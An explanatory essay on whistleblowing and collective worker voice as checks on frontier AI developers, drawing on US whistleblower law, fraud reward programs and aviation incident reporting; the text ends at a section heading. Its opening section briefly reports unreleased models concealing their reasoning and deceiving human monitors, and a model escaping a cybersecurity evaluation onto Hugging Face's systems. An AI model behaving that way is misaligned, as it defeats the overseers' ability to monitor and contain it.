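# Worker voice and insider reporting as checks on AI developers

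## What insiders know and what stops them from saying it

Whistleblowing is when an insider reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. An insider here means a current or former employee or contractor who knows non-public facts about a company. Worker voice is a broader term for any way staff try, alone or together, to change what their employer does without leaving. Both have a long history in industries such as banking, aviation and mining. More recently they have become an issue for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Regulators, customers and auditors know little about such a model until its developer releases it, and they learn some of what they would want to know only if someone who works there tells them.

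### What staff see first

Staff at a frontier developer tend to learn before anyone else about unpublished test results, incidents during development, departures from the company's safety framework, and pressure to cut testing short to launch a model on time. The safety framework is the company's published statement of the risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given level.

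A November 2026 report by the news site Axios, based on more than two dozen sources familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, gives some idea of the test results. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, the sources described internal systems that conceal their reasoning and give deceptive explanations meant to satisfy human monitors. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*, a second summary of the Axios report, adds that testers at times found the systems impossible to control. Nobody outside the companies can check these claims, because the sources are anonymous and outsiders have no access to the models. In the replies that both outlets carry, company spokespeople talked about slower releases but did not address the test results.

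Incidents sometimes come to light because they harm someone outside the company. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models, leaving traces on another company's machines. Outsiders would have no such evidence of an escape that a developer caught on its own network. Departures from a safety framework are even harder for outsiders to detect. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes whistleblowing as probably the only way for the public, regulators and even AI workers to find out whether a company applies its voluntary standards.

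David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's published safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thought necessary. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, OpenAI responded that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. People who read only the safety reports will struggle to tell which description is right, because test results don't show how much time the testers had.

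Regulators are not much better placed. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in AI laws. A law might apply to a developer only if it used more than a certain amount of computing power in training, or if its model has certain capabilities. The regulator needs those facts to show that the law applies, but cannot demand them until it has shown that. Anyone can get access to a released product and learn some of these facts by testing it, but outsiders cannot test a model that the company uses only internally. The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act has this problem. It would require covered developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, but an official cannot send a request to a company without knowing that the law covers it.

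California's frontier AI law, and New York's once it takes effect, partly address the problem by requiring large developers to file confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the developer writes the summary, and its staff are the ones who know whether it is complete.

### Three routes

Insiders' knowledge can get out in three ways. An individual can report it. Staff can act together through an open letter, a refusal to do certain work, or a union that negotiates with the employer for a defined group of workers. US labor law protects "concerted activity", which means employees acting together over their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. Finally, a private body can certify the company. In market-based certification, the developer usually chooses and pays the certifier, and it seeks certification because customers, insurers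 or the law reward it.

Certification can't substitute for insiders, because the certifier depends on them too. According to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), employees might censor themselves in front of an outside reviewer because they may worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement, and because they may all stand to gain when a model ships or the company's market value rises. The paper suggests remedies much like those a whistleblower would ask for, including interviews that staff can trust to be anonymous, a clear account from management of what the confidentiality agreements cover, and protection for employees who report problems.

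In 1970, the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people can respond when their organization gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or they can complain and press for change, which he called voice. At an AI developer the two are hard to separate. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, attributes part of the success of public criticism to the companies' fear that staff will decide they work for "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. Wiblin has a stake in this claim because he is urging people to criticize more, but if he is right, voice works partly because staff might leave. Robinson used both, resigning and then publishing his reasons. People who leave, however, no longer see new test results, and the colleagues who agreed with them lose an ally inside.

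Disclosures also differ in who receives them. An internal disclosure goes to a manager, a hotline or the board, an official one to a regulator or another public authority, and a public one to the press or the general public. The office or organization that takes the report is called the receiving body, and its independence matters a good deal. OpenAI published a whistleblowing policy in October 2024, and Transformer points out that reports under it go through the legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf. Microsoft's safety framework promises staff who raise concerns the option of anonymity and protection from retaliation. Retaliation is any harm an employer imposes because someone reported or organized, including dismissal, demotion, lawsuits and loss of pay. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Microsoft 75% for its "speak-up culture"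 and quotes that promise as evidence. The score rates a written commitment, so it is little evidence of how the company treats staff who rely on it.

The broadest evidence on official channels comes from other industries. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) assembled cases from 1978 to 2020 across 15 industries. They conclude that a government program for AI would work better if it accepted anonymous reports, protected and paid the people who made them, advised them before they reported, and had enough staff and money. Their sample consists of people who spoke up, so it offers only indirect evidence about those who considered reporting and kept quiet.

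### What the law protects by default

Most private-sector employees in the United States work at will. If a worker has no written contract, the employer can generally dismiss them for a good reason, a bad reason or no reason (Muhl 2001, *The employment-at-will doctrine*). Every state except Montana follows this rule. Union contracts once protected many workers from dismissal without just cause, but union membership has fallen to a record low, according to *Filling in the Gap* (Ali 2026), a law review note on health and safety whistleblowers.

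Legislatures have made exceptions for whistleblowers one subject at a time. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers government employees, and *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts whistleblower provisions in more than fifty other federal statutes, some of which reach private companies. The Occupational Safety and Health Act, for instance, protects people who report unsafe workplaces. Some statutes offer whistleblowers a reward, while others only let them sue after their employer has retaliated. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that existing protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones, and private companies build most of the models in question.

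State laws fill some of the gaps, but most protect a report only if the conduct was illegal or the employee reasonably believed it was. New York and Maine also protect some reports of danger to health or safety when no law has been broken. Some states require the employee to tell a supervisor before telling the government and others require the reverse, so an employee with a good case can lose it by reporting to the wrong one first.

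Employees may also have a legal duty to keep quiet. A confidentiality agreement forbids them to disclose the company's non-public information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticize the company, even using facts that are already public. OpenAI's exit agreements, which became a scandal in 2024, contained one. Employees can also be liable under trade-secret law for passing on valuable information that a company takes care to keep secret. An unpublished test result could well qualify, since it may show competitors what a model can do and how its developers achieved it. Executives are right to worry that staff could give away trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation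 of law. That immunity does not cover disclosures to an outside safety organization. In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential information with such an organization, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*.

### Dangerous but legal

Nearly all of these protections depend on somebody having broken a law. The facts in the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Geary v. United States Steel Corp* (1974) show what can happen when nobody has. George Geary had sold steel tubing to the oil and gas industry for fourteen years. He came to believe that a new casing for use under high pressure had not been tested enough and was dangerous to anyone who used it. His superiors told him to follow directions. He agreed, but kept raising the matter and took it to a vice-president. The company re-examined the product, withdrew it from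 the market, and then fired him.

The court took all of this as true, because the case had not yet reached trial, and still found that he had no claim. The majority inferred that Geary "had made a nuisance of himself" by going over his superiors' heads, and thought the company had a legitimate interest in keeping order. His good intentions made no difference. Justice Roberts, dissenting, pointed out that an employee has a legal duty to pass such information to his employer, and that the company could also have fired Geary for failing to do so.

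An AI safety researcher might do slightly better than Geary before the same court. The majority conceded that the power to dismiss is especially open to abuse when an employee has to exercise expert judgment about product safety, and it noted that Geary was only a salesman. Courts in many states now also recognize claims for firings that violate public policy, commonly including firings for whistleblowing. But the employee has to identify a clear public policy, and judges often take a narrow view of what qualifies. In 2011 the Supreme Court of Ohio rejected the claim of a man who said his employer had fired him for raising safety concerns with outside parties, because he had not identified a clear enough policy. Ali describes a West Virginia technician who reported that co-workers were sabotaging telephone lines, which is a crime there, and who alleged that someone had died as a result. He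 lost in 2023 because the court held that the criminal statute protected property and so did not establish a substantial public policy.

If even a report of a crime can fail, a warning about a lawful AI system has poor prospects. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) find it unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee if that person had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and told a government body. There is no single federal whistleblower law, and the private-sector statutes mostly cover other kinds of wrongdoing. Since 2026, California has had a whistleblower law for AI staff that covers some catastrophic dangers, and a federal bill that would go further was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

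### What else a speaker can lose

Ali's case for stronger protection relies on workers who live paycheck to paycheck. Few researchers at frontier developers live that way, and their larger stake is often equity. Technology companies commonly pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's own, in instalments over several years. Employees who lose their jobs normally forfeit any shares that have not vested. Transformer notes that most OpenAI staff work at will and could lose lucrative future payouts if the company dismissed them. In June 2024, several current OpenAI employees anonymously endorsed an open letter on the right to warn about AI. One of the organizers said in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024) that they withheld their names because they feared retaliation.

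Foreign staff who speak out can also lose their right to stay in the United States. The H-1B visa, which many technology companies use to hire specialists from abroad, depends on a sponsoring employer. After the job ends, the holder normally has at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. A retaliation lawsuit can easily take longer than that, so even a worker with a strong legal claim might have to pursue it from abroad. It is hard to know how many people at AI companies stay silent for this reason, since those who do are unlikely to say so.

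Cases from industries as different as steel and AI can be compared by asking who knew, who could speak, who received the report, what the speaker lost by making it, and what it changed. Geary, a salesman, knew and could speak to his superiors, but he had no protection for doing so. A vice-president with authority over the casing's sale received his warning. Geary lost his job for giving it, and the company took the casing off the market.

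## Fraud: protected and paid whistleblowers in finance and government contracting

US law treats people who report fraud better than almost anyone else who reports wrongdoing, and two programs pay them. The False Claims Act covers fraud against the government. Geary would have a far stronger case today if he had caught his employer billing the government for steel it never delivered. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 covers violations of securities law reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that polices what companies tell investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects people who report fraud at public companies but doesn't pay them.

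### Suing on the government's behalf

The False Claims Act became law in 1863, when contractors were cheating the Union army (Bloomberg Law, *DOJ Received Record $6.8 Billion From False Claims Act in 2025*, 2026). Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes the government three times its loss, plus penalties. Unusually, a private person, called the relator, can bring the case. Lawyers call this a qui tam suit, from a Latin phrase for someone who sues for the king as well as for himself.

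The relator files a complaint in federal court under seal, so that neither the public nor the company learns of it, and gives the Justice Department a written account of the evidence. Most relators have their own lawyer for this, according to Bankhead (2010). The department then has 60 days to investigate and decide whether to join the case, but it can ask the court for more time, and a case may stay sealed for years. If the department joins, it takes the lead, and the relator normally receives 15% to 25% of what the government recovers. If it declines, the relator can carry on alone for 25% to 30%. An employer who retaliates may have to reinstate the relator and pay double back pay. The complaint, including the relator's name, normally becomes public once the department has decided.

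Two former sales representatives of Janssen, a drugmaker owned by Johnson & Johnson, sued in 2012, alleging that the company had promoted two HIV drugs for unapproved uses and that federal health programs had paid for the resulting prescriptions. The government declined to join, but the pair took the case to trial and won. In 2025 the judge entered a judgment of about $1.6 billion, which Janssen appealed.

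That judgment accounts for a substantial part of a record annual total. Settlements and judgments in the year to September 2025 came to more than $6.8 billion, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Qui tam suits produced more than $5.3 billion of that, and relators filed 1,297 new ones, up from 980 the year before. Health care accounted for over $5.7 billion. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* cautions that the total includes large judgments still on appeal, including Janssen's, and that the government had not yet collected anything from them.

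Defendants have also argued that the private suits are unconstitutional. A federal judge in Florida agreed in September 2024, but the Eleventh Circuit reversed that decision on September 1, 2026. However, Hockeimer, Legendy and colleagues (2026) count three sitting Supreme Court Justices who have expressed strong skepticism about qui tam suits. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* reports that challenges were also pending in two other appeals courts.

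### A tip to the SEC

A Dodd-Frank whistleblower sends the SEC a tip instead of suing, and the agency decides what to do with it. To qualify for an award, they have to volunteer original information, which means facts or analysis of their own, before the SEC or certain other authorities ask them about the subject. The information also has to lead to a successful enforcement action with penalties and repayments of more than $1 million. The award is 10% to 30% of the money collected. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains that the agency presumes an award of the full 30% if it expects that amount to be $5 million or less and the whistleblower has done nothing that counts against them.

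The whistleblower can stay anonymous by acting through a lawyer, who submits the tip and passes on the SEC's questions. The SEC must learn the whistleblower's identity before it pays an award, but it does not publish the name. This is an advantage over a qui tam suit for someone who hopes to keep working in the same industry.

Whistleblowers do not have to tell their employer first, although the SEC may increase the award if they use the company's internal reporting system. It may reduce the award if they waited too long or took part in the misconduct. In fiscal year 2025 it cut eight awards for delay and four because the whistleblower took part in the misconduct or benefited financially from it. One whistleblower that year explained complicated transactions to SEC staff and pointed them to key witnesses and documents, but received nothing because the SEC had not collected any money from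 the wrongdoer.

The National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* compares recent fiscal years, which end on September 30:

| Fiscal year | Tips | Awards | Enforcement actions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023 | 18,000 | about $600 million | 784 |
| 2024 | 24,000 | $255 million | 583 |
| 2025 | 27,000 | about $60 million | 456 |
| 2026 | 26,000 | over $158 million | 348 |

The number of tips is a poor guide to the number of people reporting, since two individuals sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips in 2025. Award totals depend heavily on a few large cases, and the 2026 total went to 65 people. In *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, Smoak (2026) still thought the SEC was becoming stingier, though Smoak writes for a law firm that represents whistleblowers. The fall in enforcement actions may matter more in the long run. The SEC can make an award only after a successful case,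 often years after the tip, so fewer cases now probably mean fewer awards later, even if the tips are good.

### Protection without payment

Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The law protects employees of public companies who report what they reasonably believe to be securities fraud, certain other kinds of fraud or a breach of SEC rules. They can report to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. If the employer retaliates, the employee has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department and can win reinstatement, back pay and compensation for other losses, which together roughly restore the employee's earlier position.

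Few early complainants got even that. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the law professor Richard Moberly studied more than 700 decisions from the act's first three years. Employees won 3.6% of cases at the Labor Department's initial investigation stage and 6.5% of appeals to its administrative judges. Some losing claims may have been weak, and settlements may have removed some strong ones, but Moberly also found that officials read the law's protections narrowly. The Supreme Court made these cases easier to win in 2024, when it held that an employee must prove only that the report contributed to the employer's decision to punish them, not that the employer meant to retaliate.

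Dodd-Frank has its own retaliation remedy, with double back pay and direct access to federal court, but the Supreme Court held in 2018 that it covers only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells only a manager has to rely on Sarbanes-Oxley.

### Contracts that get in the way

A reward does little to encourage reporting by someone who believes a confidentiality agreement forbids it. SEC Rule 21F-17, in force since 2011, prohibits anyone from impeding a person's communication with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

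The SEC brought its first case under the rule in 2015, against KBR, an engineering and military contractor. KBR had witnesses in its internal investigations sign a statement before their interviews. The statement warned that they could be disciplined or fired if they discussed the matter with outsiders without the legal department's permission. The SEC knew of no one whom the statement had kept from reporting and no attempt by KBR to enforce it, but it treated the wording itself as a violation because the threat could discourage reporting. KBR paid $130,000, added a sentence saying that employees may report to government agencies without permission, and agreed to contact people who had signed the old version.

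That penalty was trivial for a company of KBR's size, but later ones have been larger. The investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million in 2023, partly for requiring departing employees to declare that they had filed no complaint with a government agency in order to receive their deferred pay. Insiders at OpenAI relied on the same rule in 2024 when they complained to the SEC about the company's agreements.

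The SEC can therefore act on a contract before it harms anyone, without finding an employee willing to testify about being silenced. But the rule protects only communication with the SEC about possible securities violations. It does not protect someone who takes a worrying test result to a journalist or a safety organization.

### How much employees uncover

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) provides the best-known evidence on who exposes fraud. It covers every reported fraud at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and identifies who brought each one to light. Employees were the largest single source, exposing 17% of the 216 frauds, according to Whistleblower Network News' *University of Chicago Researcher Finds Whistleblowers Are Best Detectors of Fraud* (2010). Short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, came next with 14.5%,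 and the SEC exposed only 6.6%. Most of the frauds were exposed by people without an inside view.

The study period predates the SEC's reward program, but qui tam suits already existed, and health care companies were especially exposed because the government pays so many of their bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees uncovered 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those elsewhere. Money plausibly explains the difference, but only a small part of the sample came from health care, and the industry may differ in other ways, such as how easily a nurse or billing clerk can recognize fraud.

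In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee who exposed the fraud said that the company had fired them, pushed them into quitting or significantly changed their responsibilities. These are the whistleblowers' own accounts, and people who kept their names out of the record may have fared better. Still, such frequent reports help explain why protection alone might not persuade someone with a well-paid job to speak.

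Companies might commit less fraud if they expect their staff to report it. The accounting researcher Heemin Lee looked for this effect among companies subject to state versions of the False Claims Act that allow private suits. According to Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?*, Lee concluded that such laws can help deter fraud. Deterrence is hard to measure, though, because nobody can count frauds that did not happen, and a fall in discovered frauds could also mean that companies had become better at hiding them.

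### Do rewards attract bad claims?

Critics of rewards worry that employees will file weak or invented claims in the hope of a settlement. Some people do waste the SEC's time. Besides the two who sent 12,000 tips, five claimants repeatedly filed frivolous award claims, and the SEC barred them from the program in fiscal year 2025.

The studies suggest that the benefits of rewarding whistleblowers outweigh the risk of attracting meritless claims. In an earlier draft, Dyck and colleagues found that rewards for exposing fraud against the government improved detection without increasing frivolous suits. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) tested this more directly, using court records of False Claims Act suits. Where financial incentives were stronger, employees filed more suits, and the government investigated for longer. It also joined a larger share of the suits, and more of them ended in a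 settlement. If higher rewards had mainly attracted opportunists, the share of suits the government joined should have fallen.

A company may settle to avoid the cost of a trial, so a settlement does not prove that the claim was true. A claim may also be true even if the government declines to join the case. Declined cases brought in $2.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries in FY 2025* (2026). Most of that appears to come from the Janssen judgment, which a court could still reduce or overturn.

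### Do rewards draw people away from internal channels?

Businesses also complain that rewards encourage employees to skip the company's compliance office and go straight to court. The Institute for Legal Reform's *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020) recommends limiting relators to 10% of the recovery if they sue without first reporting internally. The institute is part of the US Chamber of Commerce, whose members include many potential defendants, but it has a point. A company that hears about a problem early can fix it faster than a court can, and the government may take years to learn whether a sealed complaint has merit.

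Most relators seem to report problems to their employer first. For *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard and his co-authors interviewed 26 people who had brought successful qui tam suits. Of the 22 who worked inside the companies they sued, 18 had first raised the problem internally. Their median award was $3 million, yet many felt the money did not match what they had given up, as Bankhead reports.

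Internal reporting systems can also work well. Since Sarbanes-Oxley, public companies have had to offer a confidential, anonymous channel for complaints about accounting, and many hire an outside firm to run a hotline. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analyzed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 public companies. They counted a system as active if staff used it often and gave detailed information, and managers followed up. According to NAVEX's (2022) summary of their 2018 draft, companies with higher hotline use had 6.9% fewer major lawsuits over three years. Such companies also had fewer reports to outside regulators, according to NAVEX's *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting*.

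NAVEX sells hotlines and supplied the data, so it has an interest in the result. The finding is also a correlation. Companies whose managers already listen may receive more reports from employees and attract fewer lawsuits. Still, the finding is evidence against the common assumption that a busy hotline is a sign of a badly run company. Managers at an AI developer may therefore be wrong to treat an unused safety hotline as a success.

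If everyone had to report internally first, employers would know whom to watch, and dishonest managers would have time to destroy evidence. The SEC's approach seems a better compromise, since it pays more to people who use internal channels but doesn't require them to.

### Who is missing from the samples

All of these studies leave out relevant cases. Dyck and colleagues could only examine frauds that came to light, so they could not estimate what share of all fraud employees expose. Kesselheim's relators had all won money, and one who lost after ten years of litigation might have described the experience much more bitterly. Stubben and Welch had no reports from companies without a hotline or from staff who didn't trust their company's hotline.

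The omissions bias the picture in different directions. Leaving out failed relators probably makes the reward system look better for whistleblowers than it is, while leaving out employees whose warnings led a company to quietly stop a fraud makes insiders look less effective than they are. There is fairly good evidence that money brings in more useful reports, but much less evidence about how a typical whistleblower fares.

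### Why a lawful danger is different

Paying for reports works for fraud partly because fraud is a defined offence. An employee and a lawyer can compare the facts with a statute before the employee takes any risk. Fraud also involves money, and the government can pay the whistleblower out of what it recovers. The SEC and the Justice Department also employ people who can read the accounts, demand documents and build a case from one employee's partial knowledge.

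Suppose instead that a researcher at a frontier developer finds that a new model gives useful help with biological weapons, and the company releases it anyway. Unless a law requires safeguards against that danger, the researcher has no offence to report. The researcher would have one if the company had lied about the test to investors or to a government agency buying the model. The Justice Department already uses the False Claims Act against contractors who knowingly violate cybersecurity requirements. But a fraud case would concern only the lie, so a company could still release the model and avoid such a case by admitting the danger, or by staying silent where it had no duty to speak.

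The researcher's warning is also most valuable before anyone has been hurt, when there is no money to recover and a 30 percent share would be worth nothing. Proposals to pay AI whistleblowers therefore need a new source of money, such as fines for breaking a new safety law, or a fund that pays for useful warnings even if they don't lead to a penalty.

Expertise is probably the easiest part to supply. SEC investigators know how to tell whether a company has misled its shareholders, which is little help in judging a biological weapons test, but a government can hire people who can judge one. They could take the researcher's report, repeat the test and ask the company to wait. If the company refused, the government could not penalize it unless it had broken a law.

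## Aviation: confidential incident reports and the Boeing 737 MAX

People in aviation can report a danger even when nobody has broken a rule. Since 1976, pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential reports to a team of experts, who pass warnings on to whoever can fix the problem. The system is well suited to reports about confusing runway signs and pilots' own mistakes. It did not stop Boeing from selling the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people, although a Boeing employee had questioned the software involved more than two years before the first crash.

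### Why NASA receives the reports

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its way into Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. The United pilots told their company, but nobody had a way to share the information with other airlines (Hooey, 2021, *Aviation Safety Reporting System*).

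The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting program in 1975. But pilots had good reason not to tell the FAA about their mistakes, because it can fine them and suspend their licenses. Within months, the FAA agreed that NASA, which does aviation research and has no power to punish pilots, would receive and analyze the reports instead. According to its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA expected this to keep reporters anonymous and so bring in more information.

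The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. The FAA funds it and NASA runs it. Its analysts include active and retired pilots, as well as retired controllers and mechanics. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA does not let them hold ongoing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

### From a report to an alert

The reporting form has a strip at the top for the reporter's name and contact details, which analysts can use to call the reporter if something is unclear. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and sends it back as a receipt, without keeping a copy. It also removes the names of other people and companies and other identifying details, and eventually destroys the original report. The FAA promises not to ask for anyone's identity, and in 2021 it said there had been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

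Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. If they find a hazard, NASA can send a warning to the organization responsible. It calls urgent warnings Alert Bulletins and less urgent ones For Your Information notices, and discusses some of them with the FAA in a monthly teleconference.

Reports can prompt fixes to dangers that break no rules. One notice in 2023 warned that pilots could mistake an area of pavement at Los Angeles airport for part of the active airfield. The airport replied that the area met the standards, but that it would enlarge the painted X there and move it closer to the runway.

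NASA could not have ordered the airport to repaint anything, since ASRS depends entirely on the cooperation of others. NASA (2016) counted 2,212 alerts between 2006 and 2015 and 939 responses (42%). The share of problems fixed could be higher or lower, because organizations may have fixed a problem without replying or replied without fixing it.

### Limited immunity

Pilots also have a selfish reason to report. The FAA does not use ASRS reports as evidence against anyone, except when they concern a crime or an accident. If it learns of a violation from another source, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or license suspension if all of the following are true:

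- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or evidence that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they reported the incident to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip provides the proof. Controllers have a separate program with its own terms.

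People who report an accident or a crime also lose their anonymity. NASA leaves the names on when it passes crime reports to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accident reports to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. The system therefore protects people whose honest mistakes did not lead to an accident, and those mistakes are also the easiest to keep quiet about.

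### Why the counts are not accident rates

By April 2026, ASRS had received over 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). NASA says ASRS usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month, but NASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (2026) lists 9,881 reports and 52 alerts for April 2026. About half of the April reports came from airline and air taxi pilots.

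ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. That number has since grown about 25-fold without a matching increase in danger. More people fly, more of them know about ASRS, and filing a report online takes less effort than mailing a form. Counts can also fall for reasons unrelated to safety. NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet.

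The FAA advises against using ASRS data to work out trends or how common a problem is. People choose whether to report, and some do so mainly to limit their own liability. Nobody checks most of the reports, and even experienced pilots can get the facts wrong. Their estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's data. The public database is also selective and contains less than 20% of reports, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

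Charles Billings, who helped found the system, thought its value came from carefully studying the stories people told, and that counting them added little. The same caution applies to counts of AI incidents, including incidents that developers must report by law.

### Where the union has a seat

Airlines and repair companies can also set up an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), in which the employer itself agrees not to punish honest mistakes. Under the rules in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), the company, the FAA and usually a union sign an agreement, and each appoints a member of a committee that reviews reports from staff. If there is no union, someone else represents the employees.

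Suppose a mechanic realizes after a flight that he skipped a step in an inspection. He files a report, and the committee investigates and may interview him. If it accepts the report, it might ask him to retrain. Once he does, the FAA closes the matter without penalizing him. His employer cannot use the report to discipline him either, although it can act on evidence it found independently. If he refuses to retrain, the committee excludes his report and the FAA can investigate.

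The committee decides by consensus, so every member must find the outcome acceptable, even if some would have preferred another. This gives the union's representative influence over whether a report qualifies and what happens next. If the members cannot agree about a report of an apparent violation, the FAA's representative decides whether to accept it.

An employee's report may also implicate a colleague. The committee can then invite the colleague to file a report and get the same protection. This makes it easier to be honest about a mistake that two people made together.

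ASAP excludes deliberate and reckless violations, as well as reports that appear to involve crime, drugs, alcohol or intentional falsification. The committee can recommend changes to a faulty procedure, but management can decline them as long as someone records the reason. The FAA protects the reports from public disclosure, so outsiders cannot easily check how often managers decline. Any party can leave the program at any time, for any reason.

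It is hard to measure how much safer these programs make flying. The Air Charter Safety Foundation runs one for charter companies, and its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) shows monthly reports falling from 210 in January to 146 in June. The foundation suggests winter weather, better training and safer flying as possible reasons, but says staff may also have become less willing to report.

Still, ASAP is the clearest case so far of individual reporting and collective representation strengthening each other. The mechanic decides alone whether to report, but his union helped negotiate the terms and takes part in judging his case. He would have much less reason to trust the process if management alone promised confidentiality.

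### The 737 MAX: a flaw that insiders had noticed

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were nearly new 737 MAXs, and on each one a faulty sensor triggered software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and positioned differently, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. The software could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had not told pilots that the system existed.

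A different crew had faced the same problem on the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out what was happening and told them to cut power to the control that MCAS was moving. They landed safely, but the captain left this step out of the maintenance log, so the next crew did not learn how to save the aircraft. As in 1974, news of a near miss did not reach the people who most needed it. Better incident reporting might have helped the next crew, but it would not have corrected the design.

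According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a Boeing employee raised concerns inside the company in 2016 about MCAS activating repeatedly and about how faulty sensor data would affect it. The committee considers both problems core factors in the two crashes. His colleagues dismissed some of the issues or did not investigate them thoroughly, and Boeing did not adequately change the design.

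One of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS in a flight simulator, and found the condition "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA or its customers about the test. The committee found that no rule required it to, so an engineer who wanted to report the company for withholding the result would have had trouble identifying a violation.

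### Certification by Boeing's own employees

The employee who raised the concerns in 2016 was an authorized representative. Boeing paid him, but the FAA had allowed him to check on its behalf whether designs met its requirements. The FAA delegates much of its certification work this way because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft well and the agency would otherwise need many more engineers of its own.

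His position should have given him an unusually direct route to the regulator. Yet he did not pass his concerns to the FAA, and the committee found several cases in which other representatives failed to disclose important information. According to an internal email, one representative agreed in 2013 with a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, which would avoid stricter certification and more pilot training. Private certifiers often face a similar conflict, but they do not normally report to managers at the company they assess.

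In a statement released the same month as its report, the House Transportation Committee (2020) cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey. Of the representatives who responded, 39% said they felt "undue pressure" from management to make decisions in the company's interest. The survey does not show how many gave in, and people who felt pressured may have been more likely to respond. But Boeing had this warning about its certification work before the FAA approved the MAX in March 2017.

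The committee describes several cases in which the FAA's technical experts judged a Boeing design potentially unsafe and their managers sided with Boeing. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff from February 2020, 49% of respondents did not believe the agency would address safety concerns, and 34% gave fear of retribution as one reason colleagues kept quiet. A Boeing representative considering going to the FAA might reasonably have wondered whether it would help.

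### What came out after two crashes

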